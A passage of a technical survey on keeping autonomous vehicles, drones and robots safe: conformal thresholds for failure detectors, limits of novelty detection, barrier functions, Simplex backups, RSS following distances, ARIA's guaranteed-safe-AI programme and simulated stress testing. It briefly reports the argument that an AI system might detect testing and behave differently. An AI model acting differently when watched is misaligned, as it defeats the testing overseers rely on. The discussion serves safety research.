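Every detector that produces a score needs a threshold, and engineers increasingly set it by conformal prediction, a statistical method that caps the rate of one kind of error. With 99 calibration cases and a target of 5 percent false alarms, it works like this:

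1. Collect 99 familiar cases that played no part in training the detector.
2. Calculate the score of each case and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Calculate *k* = (*n* + 1) × (1 − *α*), rounded up to a whole number, where *n* is the number of cases and *α* is the target. Here *k* is 100 × 0.95 = 95.
4. Use the 95th smallest score as the threshold, and raise an alarm whenever a new score is higher.

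A new case of a familiar kind is guaranteed to have at most a 5 percent chance of setting off a false alarm. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the standard proof. If nothing distinguishes the new case from the 99 calibration cases, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all the scores. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks from 96th to 100th, which has a 5 percent chance of happening. The proof requires no assumptions about how the scores are distributed or how well they detect unfamiliar cases.

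The 5 percent is an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected. For a particular set of 99, the true rate will be between 3 and 7 percent about two times in three.

Small sets need particular care. A 5 percent target requires at least 19 cases, and with exactly 19 the threshold is the highest score. Huang and colleagues set their thresholds this way, from 19 successful runs per task. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), on another failure detector for robots, leaves out the correction for sample size and so treats its error level as approximate. With 10 runs and a 10 percent target, the uncorrected threshold would be the ninth smallest score, and 18 percent of new successful runs would exceed it.

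For robots, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) states the guarantee as a cap on the probability of any false alarm during a new successful run, with no limit on misses. A detector with random scores would have the same guarantee and would catch about 5 percent of novel situations.

To limit misses, engineers have to calibrate on dangerous cases, which are harder to collect. *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Marques, Fang and colleagues, 2026) did this in simulation. A vision-language model received a camera image with the car's planned path drawn on it and predicted whether the path would lead to a collision. On its own, the model flagged 4.6 percent of the dangerous images and 0.3 percent of the safe ones. The researchers then trained a simple classifier on the model's internal state and calibrated its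 score on paths that had ended in collisions, aiming to catch 90 percent. On scenarios absent from the calibration data, the classifier caught 77.5 percent of the dangerous images and falsely flagged 27.7 percent of the safe ones.

### When new cases differ from the calibration cases

The target of 90 percent would have held, on average, if the new scenarios had been exchangeable with the old ones. Cases are exchangeable if reordering them would not change their joint probability. This formalizes the assumption that nothing distinguishes the new case from the rest.

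Suppose engineers calibrate a detector in summer, and low winter sun then raises the scores of familiar streets. If 30 percent of winter scenes exceed the threshold, the false-alarm rate is 30 percent, whatever the target was. *Robust Validation* (2020) states that the guarantee fails "if even the marginal distribution over X changes", so a change in the mix of inputs is enough to break it. Engineers also cannot count 99 consecutive images from one drive as 99 separate cases, because the images are nearly identical. Huang and colleagues therefore used only the highest score from each run.

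Statisticians have adapted the method to recover part of the guarantee. If engineers know how the mix has changed, they can reweight the calibration cases. For example, if snow made up 5 percent of those cases but makes up half of winter driving, each snowy case should count ten times as much and each of the others about half as much. This restores the guarantee if snowy scenes are otherwise the same as before. But a set of 99 would contain only about five snowy cases, so the threshold would depend heavily on them, and reweighting cannot make up for a condition missing from the set.

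If engineers know only that the change is limited, they can follow *Robust Validation* and choose a threshold that works for every change up to a stated size, but a higher alarm threshold will usually mean more misses. *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) instead keeps the ordinary threshold and subtracts penalties from the guarantee. If the penalties came to 3 percentage points, a 5 percent target would become a limit of 8 percent. Either way, engineers have to justify a number in the safety case for how far the world may depart from the calibration data.

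A third option is to adjust the threshold during operation. After each false alarm, the system raises the threshold by 0.95 of a small step, and after each familiar case without an alarm, it lowers it by 0.05 of a step. These changes balance when one familiar case in twenty causes an alarm, so the long-run false-alarm rate approaches 5 percent even if conditions keep changing. But someone has to determine afterwards whether each case was familiar, and the rate can still be far above 5 percent for a short period, such as the first week of snow.

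Marques and colleagues gave more weight to calibration images that resembled the current one. This raised detection from 77.5 to 89.6 percent, almost the target, but it also raised false alarms to 51.8 percent of safe images, a rate that would make a car hardly usable if it responded to every alarm.

Engineers cannot use any of these versions to determine how many novel situations the detector will miss, because nobody knows in advance how much those situations will differ from the calibration cases.

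### What false alarms cost

In the invented example used for the risk sum, a more sensitive detector missed half as many new situations but raised ten times as many false alarms.

| Per million km | Original setting | More sensitive setting |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from missed situations | 0.50 (10 situations) | 0.25 (5 situations) |
| Harm from detected situations | 0.45 (90 situations) | 0.48 (95 situations) |
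| Harm from false alarms | 0.10 (1,000 alarms) | 1.00 (10,000 alarms) |
| Total harm | 1.05 | 1.73 |
| Share of alarms that are genuine | 8% | 1% |

Detecting a new situation lowers the probability of harm from 5 to 0.5 percent, while each false alarm has a 0.01 percent chance of causing harm. One extra detection therefore prevents as much harm, on average, as 450 false alarms cause. The sensitive setting adds 1,800 false alarms for each extra detection, so it causes more harm than it prevents.

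Even at the original setting, where the detector catches 90 percent of novel situations, only about 8 percent of alarms are genuine because novel situations are so rare. People who respond to the alarms will learn to expect nothing wrong. If every alarm goes to remote staff, the sensitive setting also sends them nine times as many requests, which could overload them as the power cut in San Francisco overloaded Waymo's staff.

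A false-alarm target needs a unit, such as a trip or a second of driving. A limit of 5 percent per 10 km trip allows 5,000 false alarms per million kilometres, five times the original setting. To reduce that to 1,000, engineers would need a 1 percent target and at least 99 calibration trips. If the 5 percent applied to every second of driving, the car would have a false alarm about every 20 seconds.

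*Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) points out that fast detection isn't enough, since a detector that raises an alarm at the start of every run is useless despite its excellent detection time.

Engineers can sometimes make false alarms less harmful instead of less frequent. Ünal and colleagues note that an unnecessary fallback in dense traffic is a hazard, but easing off the accelerator may not be. If a gentler response protected people equally well in novel situations and cut the harm from each false alarm to a fifth, the sensitive setting would result in slightly fewer harms, at 0.93 per million kilometres against 0.97.

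### Limits on learning to detect the unfamiliar

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked when an algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar examples alone. They say an algorithm can learn this if its expected error approaches the lowest that any detector of its type could achieve as the number of examples grows. This must hold for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data the algorithm might face.

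"Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?" (Fang et al., 2022) proves that no nontrivial type of detector can learn to recognize unfamiliar inputs if there is no restriction on how familiar and unfamiliar inputs are distributed. One obstacle is that the two can overlap. If an input could be either familiar or unfamiliar, the best verdict depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are, which the training data don't show.

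Even if familiar and unfamiliar situations never overlap, a detector may be unable to learn to tell them apart. Any finite set of examples has gaps, and the data can't show whether a gap represents something familiar but rare or something unfamiliar. If a year of recordings contains no horse-drawn carts, carts may be a rare part of normal traffic or may never appear there. For ordinary fully connected neural networks, Fang and colleagues showed that learning without overlap is possible only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The number of possible digital images is finite, but it is too large for this result to offer much reassurance. Fang and colleagues concluded that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

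*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extended the impossibility results to a threshold-independent measure of how well a detector ranks inputs, so better calibration can't remove the problem.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, proved that detection is learnable when every unfamiliar input lies more than a known distance from every familiar one. The detector can then accept whatever lies within that distance of a training example and reject the rest. But it may need an enormous number of examples. If ten numbers describe each scene, and familiar scenes fill a region ten times as wide as that distance in every direction, covering the region takes billions of examples.

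In practice, a detector need only catch novelty that matters to the decision. A lorry with an unfamiliar pattern on its side is new, but a car that keeps its distance from all lorries will be safe behind it. Missing a new situation increases the risk sum only if the agent's normal action is more dangerous there than its fallback. Adejumo and colleagues apply this principle by labelling combinations of scene and action, rather than scenes alone, as normal or anomalous.

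This makes the task smaller and is probably the right aim. But the detector then has to identify which novelty matters, which requires some ability to predict what an action will lead to in an unfamiliar situation. The monitor that caught only 19 of 40 failures to react had this difficulty.

### Is a familiar situation a safe one?

*An Online Data-Driven Emergency-Response Method for Autonomous Agents in Unforeseen Situations* (Maguire, Ketz and colleagues, 2021) uses the novelty score both to signal that a situation is new and to choose the agent's actions. The reasoning is that actions that make the scene more familiar should return the agent to conditions it can handle. For instance, a drone that struggles with turbulence near the ground becomes safer by climbing back to where it normally flies.

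The system uses an autoencoder trained on 72,000 images from an hour of simulated driving in a town without obstacles. During operation, it fits a curve to the last 15 reconstruction errors and extends it about a third of a second ahead. If the last three predicted errors are all above a threshold, the emergency response takes over the steering, brakes and accelerator for 1.5 seconds.

In this response, the agent first tries varied actions and measures how fast the error grows after each. It uses these measurements to estimate how the growth depends on the action, giving recent measurements more weight. Within a quarter of a second, it stops exploring and chooses the action with the lowest estimated growth. It aims to slow the error's growth because the error may rise whatever the agent does. For example, when a car approaches an obstacle that it can't steer around, braking only makes the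 error rise more slowly.

Maguire and colleagues tested the method with nine stationary obstacles, including parked cars, a rubbish container and a vending machine. At 20 km/h the car avoided 71 percent of collisions, compared with 24 percent when it took random actions and none when it took no action. At 30 km/h, where the researchers triggered the response by hand, the figures were 68.8, 25 and 0 percent.

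Random actions are a weak comparison. The system detected obstacles from about 8 metres away on average, and a car at 20 km/h that brakes at 7 m/s² stops in just over 2 metres, or about 5 metres with a half-second delay. Full braking alone would probably have avoided most of these collisions, but the researchers did not test it. They also did not report how often the detector raised false alarms.

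A more basic problem with treating familiar situations as safe is that dangerous ones can look familiar too. In some runs, the error fell sharply because the car turned towards the next lane and the obstacle left the camera's view. That was a good result with stationary obstacles and no other traffic. On a real road, the next lane might contain an oncoming lorry, which would look familiar if the training data included traffic. After the Cruise crash, the street ahead may have looked ordinary in a forward camera's view while the woman was under the car.

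Familiarity is a useful sign of safety when the training data come from safe operation and the camera shows everything that could be harmed. A safety case that relied on familiarity would need evidence that low error goes with low risk in situations unlike the training data, which is very hard to get. Engineers may find it easier to justify an alarm that switches the agent to a simpler controller, if they have proved that the controller is safe under stated assumptions.

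## Proving that a safe action always remains available

A controller that takes over when an alarm sounds must keep the agent safe no matter what state the agent is in at that moment. Engineers can sometimes prove that it will by identifying a set of states in which at least one action always avoids harm, then designing the agent never to leave that set.

Suppose a warehouse robot drives in a straight line and can brake at 2 m/s². From a speed of *v* m/s it stops within *v*²/4 metres, so at 2 m/s it needs 1 metre. Its safe set contains every combination of speed and gap to the nearest object ahead in which the gap is at least the stopping distance. If the robot brakes from anywhere in the set, its stopping distance shrinks as fast as the gap does, so it stays in the set until it stops. A robot that starts in the set and brakes whenever it reaches the edge of the set will therefore never hit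 the object.

This proof does not depend on what the object is, so it also covers objects that no designer imagined. But it assumes that the object stands still, that the sensor measures the distance correctly and that the brakes deliver 2 m/s². Someone stepping out from behind a shelf would violate the first assumption, a glass door might violate the second, and a wet floor might violate the third.

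Control theorists call a set of states control invariant if some controller can keep the system inside it forever. Such a set is usually smaller than the set of states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. A robot 10 centimetres from a wall and moving towards it at 2 m/s has not hit anything, but it can no longer avoid the collision.

### Finding the safe set

Reachability analysis finds the safe set by working backwards. Engineers start with the states that count as collisions, then add every state from which the agent could be forced into a collision, whatever it does, if its surroundings behave as badly as the designers allow for. The remaining states form the largest possible safe set.

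The usual method, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, solves an equation over the whole range of states, and the computation grows very quickly with the number of variables. With 100 grid points per variable, the warehouse robot's two variables, speed and distance, need 10,000 points. The simplified aircraft model in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) has eight variables and would need 10 million billion points.

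For an agent that moves in discrete steps, engineers can use the same backward reasoning to build a shield, which blocks or corrects unsafe actions from a learned policy. For example, suppose a cleaning robot can move one metre per step and uses one or two units of charge per step, even if it waits. It must not run out of charge away from its charger, so the engineers first exclude the states in which it has done so. They then exclude any state from which every action might lead to an excluded state, and repeat this until there are no more to exclude. In the remaining states, the robot has at least two units of charge for every metre to the charger. If it is 4 metres away with 10 units and the policy's next action is to move a metre further away, it could end up 5 metres away with only 8 units, so the shield blocks the move.

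A shield can also help a policy complete its missions, but blocking bad actions doesn't ensure that the policy will choose good ones. In *Aero-VPA* (2026), a learned drone policy completed one mission in 6 or 7 of 36 attempts without a shield and in 19 or 20 with one. With the shield, it still failed 86 of 180 missions overall.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function spares engineers from mapping every state. They write a function *h*(*x*) of the agent's state *x* that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. A filter then permits an action only if

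d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*α* × *h*(*x*),

where d*h*/d*t* is the rate at which *h* would change under that action and *α* is a positive constant. Deep inside the set, *h* may fall quickly. Near the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all, so it never drops below zero.

If a robot can set its speed directly, *h* can be its distance from a wall. With *α* at 0.5 per second, the robot may approach at up to 2 m/s when it is 4 metres away, but only up to 0.5 m/s when it is 1 metre away. When the policy's action would exceed this limit, the filter usually replaces it with the closest permitted action.

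Drones and cars cannot change speed instantly, so their filters also need to take acceleration into account. *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (2026) uses the condition

*h*″ + 4*h*′ + 4*h* ≥ 0,

where *h*′ is the rate of change of *h* and *h*″ is the rate of change of *h*′. Its settings do not guarantee that the filter will always find a permitted action. If *h* is the distance to an obstacle, a drone 8 metres away and approaching at 12 m/s would have to decelerate at 16 m/s². A drone that can manage only 10 m/s² has no permitted action, even though full braking would stop it in 7.2 metres. To claim a proof, engineers must also show that the condition can always be met within the limits of the motors.

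Writing a suitable *h* by hand is difficult for complicated systems, so researchers also train neural networks to represent it. They then have to verify that the network meets the condition in every relevant state. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) moves this check to runtime, when the system can verify the condition in the states it actually encounters.

### An unverified controller with a verified backup

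Engineers can also leave the main controller unverified and prove only that a backup can rescue the agent. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes the standard design, called Simplex. A high-performance controller, which may be a learned policy, normally runs the system. A runtime monitor checks whether this is still safe and, if not, switches to a simple, safe controller. *GURU* (2026) traces the design to work by Lui Sha in 2001 and describes its spread to aircraft and spacecraft. The standards organisation ASTM International calls the same approach run-time assurance and sets it out for aircraft in its standard practice F3269.

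*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the backup controller does not need to do everything the main controller does. A controller that only has to land a drone is much easier to verify than one that delivers parcels. The backup should also work differently from the main controller because, as *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out, identical copies can share the same design fault.

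The monitor has to switch to the backup while the backup can still succeed. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary object, and the backup can slow it at 4 m/s², which stops it in 50 metres. If measuring and switching take 0.3 seconds, the car covers another 6 metres before the brakes act, so the monitor must switch at least 56 metres from the object. If it waits until 50 metres, the car will hit the object at about 7 m/s. A novelty detector can also trigger the switch, but its alarm must come early enough for the backup to succeed.

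Singletary and colleagues find the deadline for switching to the backup by simulating what would happen if it took over immediately. The current state counts as safe if the simulated aircraft stays within its limits for a fixed time and ends in a small set of states already known to be safe. The computer must run a new simulation at every step, but it doesn't need a map of all possible states.

The safe set found this way depends on the backup. A car whose only backup is to brake must treat some states as unsafe even if it could easily steer out of danger. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) therefore simulates several backups in parallel, which took about 32 milliseconds per step on a drone's onboard computer.

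In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the monitor returns control to the main controller once the system is safe and stable.

### Flight tests

Singletary and colleagues tested their system on a modified F-16 fighter in September 2024. A human pilot took the place of the unverified controller and tried to break the limits. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes an earlier simulation in which a neural network flew the same aircraft.

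The backup was a level 180-degree turn. Instead of switching to it abruptly, the system blended the two sets of commands:

command = (1 − *λ*) × pilot's command + *λ* × backup's command.

The weight *λ* was 1 at the edge of the safe set and fell towards zero further inside, so the pilot had nearly full control when the aircraft was well within its limits.

The tests covered 14 scenarios over five flights. In one, the aircraft had to stay between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to push it through the ceiling and then the floor. In others, he flew at a geofence, an invisible boundary in the air, sometimes while also diving towards the floor. The aircraft never crossed the altitude limits or the geofence. It bobbed slightly near the floor because the engineers had chosen to leave the pilot some control there.

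The limits on g-force held less well. The permitted range was 0.2 to 4 g, and the measured force briefly went outside it by fractions of a g. The engineers had capped the commanded force, assuming that the real force follows the command with a simple lag and never overshoots, but the aircraft's actual response was more complicated. Their model also ignored wind and treated the aircraft as a single point. Singletary and colleagues say that a margin or a better model would have prevented the overshoots.

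Fourteen successes are weak statistical evidence, since a system that failed one such test in five would still have about a 4 percent chance of passing them all. The flights are more useful as a check on the model, because they showed where the aircraft differed from the proof's assumptions and by how much.

Recent drone experiments have produced similar results at a smaller scale, with much of the perception problem removed. In *Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation Using Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2026), a drone flew three times through a course with nine obstacles while cameras around the room tracked its position 240 times a second. In *Policy Library CBF*, the drone faced 10 and 12 virtual moving obstacles and was given their exact positions and speeds.

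*FastBridge* (2026) reports four collision-free flights through a scene the researchers had reconstructed beforehand. The filter found a permitted command in 4,091 of 4,092 steps. Its commands were typically about 80 milliseconds old. A drone flying at 2 m/s covers 16 centimetres in that time, nearly as much as the smallest clearance in the tests. The guarantee does not yet extend to the physical drone.

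### A safe distance behind another car

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, point out that a car hemmed in on a motorway can do nothing if a neighbouring car swerves into it. They therefore aimed to prove that a car would never cause an accident, rather than that it would never be in one. Their rules, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), express ordinary duties, such as not hitting the car in front, as formulas. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes the aim as rules that can be mathematically proved to prevent collisions when followed.

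For two cars travelling in the same direction, the minimum safe gap is

*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² / (2*b*) − *w*² / (2*B*),

or zero if this is negative. Here *v* is the rear car's speed and *w* the lead car's. The rear car takes a time *ρ* to respond, during which it may still be accelerating at up to *a*, and then brakes at *b* or harder. The lead car brakes at no more than *B*. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before braking, the third its braking distance, and the last the lead car's braking distance.

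If both cars travel at 20 m/s, the response time is 0.5 seconds, and *a*, *b* and *B* are 2, 4 and 8 m/s², the gap is

*d* = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40 metres.

The proof uses induction over time. No collision can happen while the gap is safe. When the gap becomes too short, the rear car responds within half a second and brakes until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The formula ensures that the rear car doesn't hit the lead car while this happens. The argument then starts again from the new situation. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies this rule and the one for cars driving towards each other.

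The proof holds no matter why the lead driver brakes, but its assumptions can be false on ice.

| Condition | Rear car's braking | Lead car's braking | Required gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 40 m |
| Ice under both cars | 2 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 71 m |
| Ice under the rear car only | 2 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 96 m |

In the last case, if the rear car doesn't know about the ice and keeps a gap of 40 metres, it will hit the stationary lead car at about 15 m/s (33 mph). The theorem is still correct, but its assumption that the car can brake at 4 m/s² has failed.

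Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledged that such parameters could differ on ice or snow, and wanted regulators to set reasonable values. Always assuming the worst is impractical. If the rear car had to allow for the lead car stopping instantly, it would need a gap of 65 metres even on a dry road. They thought that treating every car ahead as stationary would not allow normal traffic.

*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examines the assumptions behind RSS. It came from a joint project with Intel, which then owned Mobileye, RSS's developer. A car brakes less well downhill, in a bend, or with hot or worn brakes. It also cannot determine how hard the car in front can brake, since owners fit better tyres and brakes. Even a measured value may be wrong, and assuming the worst value for everything would produce a car that few people would want to use.

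Koopman and colleagues also found a case that the formula misses. It compares where the two cars come to rest, but a car with good brakes can hit one with poor brakes while both are still moving. If the lead car brakes at 4 m/s² and the rear car at 8, with the other figures unchanged, the formula gives a safe distance of zero. The rear car actually needs about 1.9 metres, because it keeps closing on the lead car during its response time and for a moment afterwards. The original proof had assumed that the lead car could brake harder, so they added a term for when the rear car can.

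They handle changing conditions by dividing the operating domain into many small ones, each with fixed limits on friction, slope and so on. Engineers prove the rule separately for each small domain, and the remaining uncertainty is whether the car has correctly identified which one it is in. *VLM-CASE* (2026) proposes a related approach that uses a vision-language model to help the car adapt its safety limits to the conditions. With either approach, a car that mistakes ice for wet tarmac will leave too small a gap.

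RSS might not have saved the pedestrian in Tempe. Its rules also cover pedestrians, but if the car had applied them to its software's wrong predictions of her path, its course could have satisfied the rules until it was too late.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed extending this kind of proof to AI systems in general, including ones more capable than people. They argue that tests cannot give enough confidence in such systems, partly because a system might detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Their approach needs three components:

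- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world
- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, showing that the system meets the specification according to the world model

In the two-car example, the world model contains the equations of motion and the braking limits, the specification is that the rear car must not hit the lead car, and the proof is the induction argument.

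Nobody can predict human behaviour exactly, so the world model can include a range of possible human actions. The proof must then hold for all of them. In RSS, for example, the lead driver may brake at any rate up to 8 m/s².

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. At the bottom level, there is no explicit model and the assumptions are hidden in the training data. Higher levels include, in ascending order, learned simulators that nobody can inspect, models that experts have fully audited, and models proved to agree with the laws of physics. The top level needs no model because the specification holds in every possible world.

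Their example of a driverless car combines the proposal with Simplex. The car follows a full set of rules in the scenarios its designers have modelled. Runtime monitors check whether the model's assumptions still hold. If an assumption fails, a backup takes over and follows a smaller set of core rules, using a model that assumes less about the surroundings.

An ordinary AI system could do much of the work of writing models and finding proofs, because a small program can check a proof regardless of who or what found it. A person would still have to judge whether the model and specification were the right ones.

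### What has been built since

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, has backed a programme based on these ideas with £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. The original plan, described in ARIA's *Funded projects*, included £18 million for a non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning. Other teams would then use the resulting "gatekeeper" AI in products for tasks such as optimising energy networks.

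The programme has since changed direction. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said he had stopped the machine-learning part because general AI models were improving so quickly that he expected them to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann says the £18 million went into tools for mathematical modelling and proof instead. She also thinks timely international agreement on using gatekeepers has become less likely.

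ARIA dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and funded eight projects in cybersecurity. Existing projects on physical systems continued. Ammann still counts a main controller with a monitor and a certified backup among the possible later applications.

Software is a more promising place to start because engineers can describe a program much more completely than they can describe a street. Ammann cites HACMS, an earlier American military programme whose verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. *Containment Verification* (2026) proves limits on the actions available to a language-model agent, though the proof covers a model of the controlling program rather than the running code.

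These techniques do not yet prove that a general AI system will behave safely. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that they could not provide strong assurance about how the most advanced systems behave.

### Can anyone write an adequate world model?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson objects that a proof applies to symbols, not to the world. His example is the rover that landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that its landing software was free of certain internal faults, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. By one analysis he cites, software accounts for only about 20 percent of the risk of failure in Mars missions. He expects the most serious threats from AI to be even harder to model, because they involve human bodies and minds.

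One of his examples is a machine that makes DNA. He argues that scientists might have to simulate a human body for years to prove that a new sequence could never harm anyone. A commenter replied that Dalrymple and colleagues had included a much narrower goal, a machine that provably cannot make any of the pathogens on a list. That goal is more realistic, but it gives no protection against dangerous sequences that aren't on the list. The RSS proof can cover unforeseen events because a few numbers, such as speed and braking, describe everything that matters about the lead car. Nobody has found a comparably short description of what makes a sequence harmful.

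Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, argues in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that using a world model doesn't solve the problem, because someone must still show that the model matches reality. He would rather people spent that time working out directly what could go wrong.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. They add that a proof can allow for errors in the model. If the probability that the model is wrong is at most *ε* at each step, a plan proved safe for *n* steps has a probability of at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ of being safe in reality.

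Small risks add up over many steps, as they do with a cap on the risk of each action. If a car makes ten decisions a second and *ε* is one in a million, the guarantee falls to about 96.5 percent after an hour. Limiting the risk to one in a billion per hour would require an *ε* of about 3 in 100 trillion. Many errors in a model would be harmless, so the true risk could be much lower, but showing that would take more evidence.

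*Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, a LessWrong post by David Manheim, offers RSS as a practical example of provable safety. One critic objected that a car following the rules could still crash if the road was more slippery than it estimated. Another doubted that a proven gate around an unsafe driving system could work, because it would either restrict the car too much to drive well or allow actions that nobody could prove safe. Manheim answered that checking distances and limiting speed would enforce most of the rules.

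The computer scientist Tom Dietterich commented that "safety in an open world cannot be proved", because the car would need a perfect measure of its own ignorance. Manheim agreed in general but defended the narrower claim about not causing accidents. Dietterich suggested speaking of "provable safety modulo assumptions" and measuring progress by how much researchers can reduce those assumptions. Manheim changed the post's title accordingly.

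*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) shows that the amount of information in a case limits what a proof system can certify, however much computing power is available. This limit matters less to engineers who can choose a simple backup than to anyone trying to verify a large neural network directly.

The critics are probably right about open-ended systems for now. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves say that proving a chatbot's advice harmless would require a very detailed world model, and that people disagree about what counts as harm. Proofs about a car's following distance or an aircraft's altitude rest on few assumptions, and engineers can measure how often those assumptions fail. If a car meets unexpected ice once every 100,000 kilometres and recognises it nine times out of ten, it will drive in conditions its proof doesn't cover about once every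 million kilometres. How often this causes a crash depends on how often the car in front brakes hard at the same moment, which engineers can estimate from traffic data.

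## Searching for failures before deployment

A proof about following distance holds only under its stated assumptions, and a patch of ice can violate those assumptions. Engineers therefore also search for situations in which the whole agent fails. They do most of this in simulation, where a crash hurts nobody and a computer can try far more situations than a test driver could.

### The procedure

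Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, distinguish three levels of detail in describing a scenario. A functional scenario is a description in words, such as "a car cuts in ahead of a truck". A logical scenario gives ranges and probabilities for its parameters, for example a gap of 5 to 40 metres. A concrete scenario gives every parameter a single value, and only a concrete scenario can run in a simulator. The usual procedure has five steps:

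1. Engineers choose the parameters and estimate how often each value occurs in real use.
2. A program picks concrete scenarios, either at random or by searching for bad outcomes.
3. The agent runs in each simulated scenario, and the program records collisions and near misses.
4. Engineers repeat a selection of the scenarios on a test track or a road.
5. They add the confirmed failures to the list of hazardous scenarios, with the conditions that triggered them.

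The last step moves a scenario from ISO 21448's unknown hazardous area to its known hazardous area. The selection in step 4 should include some scenarios that the agent passed, because engineers who repeat only the failures will find crashes that occur only in the simulator but miss real ones that the simulator failed to reproduce.

The choice of parameters limits which failures a search can find. In the Cruise crash, another car threw a pedestrian into the driverless car's path. If a test program had described pedestrians only by their walking speed and direction, it could have run for years without producing that scenario.

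### Random sampling

The simplest method is to draw scenarios as often as they occur in real use and count the failures. The estimated failure rate is

*r* = (1/*n*) × Σ *F*(*xᵢ*), summed over all *n* runs,

where *xᵢ* is the scenario in run *i*, and *F*(*xᵢ*) is 1 if the agent fails in it and 0 otherwise.

Estimating how often an agent fails takes many runs when failures are rare. A count of rare events typically varies by about its square root, so engineers need to see about 100 failures to get an estimate that is usually within 10 percent of the true rate. If the agent fails once per million scenarios, that takes about 100 million runs.

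In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) ran 2,000 random simulations of Torc Robotics's commercial driving system for trucks. In each run, another vehicle cut in ahead of the truck while random errors distorted the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The runs took 26 hours and produced no collisions. This result shows only, with 95 percent confidence, that the collision rate in this scenario was below about 0.15 percent. At the same pace, 100 million runs would take 150 years on one machine.

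### Searching for the likeliest failure

Adaptive stress testing replaces chance with a search. A second program controls the disturbances that the agent faces, such as sensor errors, wind or the movements of other vehicles, and learns by trial and error how to make the agent fail. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, have it look for the sequence of disturbances *x*₁ to *x*ₜ with the highest value of

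*p*(*x*₁) × *p*(*x*₂) × … × *p*(*x*ₜ), provided that the run ends in a failure,

where *p* is the probability (or, for continuous disturbances, the probability density) of each disturbance. The program earns the logarithm of *p* at every step, so unlikely disturbances cost it more. If the run ends without a failure, it also pays a penalty that grows with the distance by which the agent escaped. Near misses therefore guide it towards failures.

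The search looks for likely failures because it can almost always find unlikely ones. An oncoming car can always swerve across the road at the last moment, for example, but engineers learn little from that. Suppose a car would crash after either one sensor error of four standard deviations or five successive errors of one standard deviation each. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, and all the others are zero, the five small errors are about 245 times as likely as the single large one, so they are the failure to fix first.

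Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They searched 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft and found near mid-air collisions in 18. Random sampling with the same computing time found none. With three aircraft, the search found near mid-air collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. In the encounters where the search found none, nobody could tell whether the system was safe or the search had missed something.

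The results of a search also depend on how accurate its probabilities are. Some of the near collisions happened because a pilot suddenly flew towards the other aircraft. Lee and colleagues thought this was even rarer than their model implied, because their simulator left out the early warnings that real pilots receive.

Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) noted in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that adaptive stress testing also tends to find crashes that no driver could have avoided, and to find the same types repeatedly. They found a wider range of failures by adding knowledge about driving to the search.

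The truck experiment shows the same weakness in a commercial system. Warner and colleagues compared adaptive stress testing with a method that repeatedly keeps the most dangerous 30 percent of its error sequences and trains a generative model to produce more like them.

| Method | Training runs | Test runs | Test runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | None | 2,000 | 0% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 1,000 | 300 | 95% |
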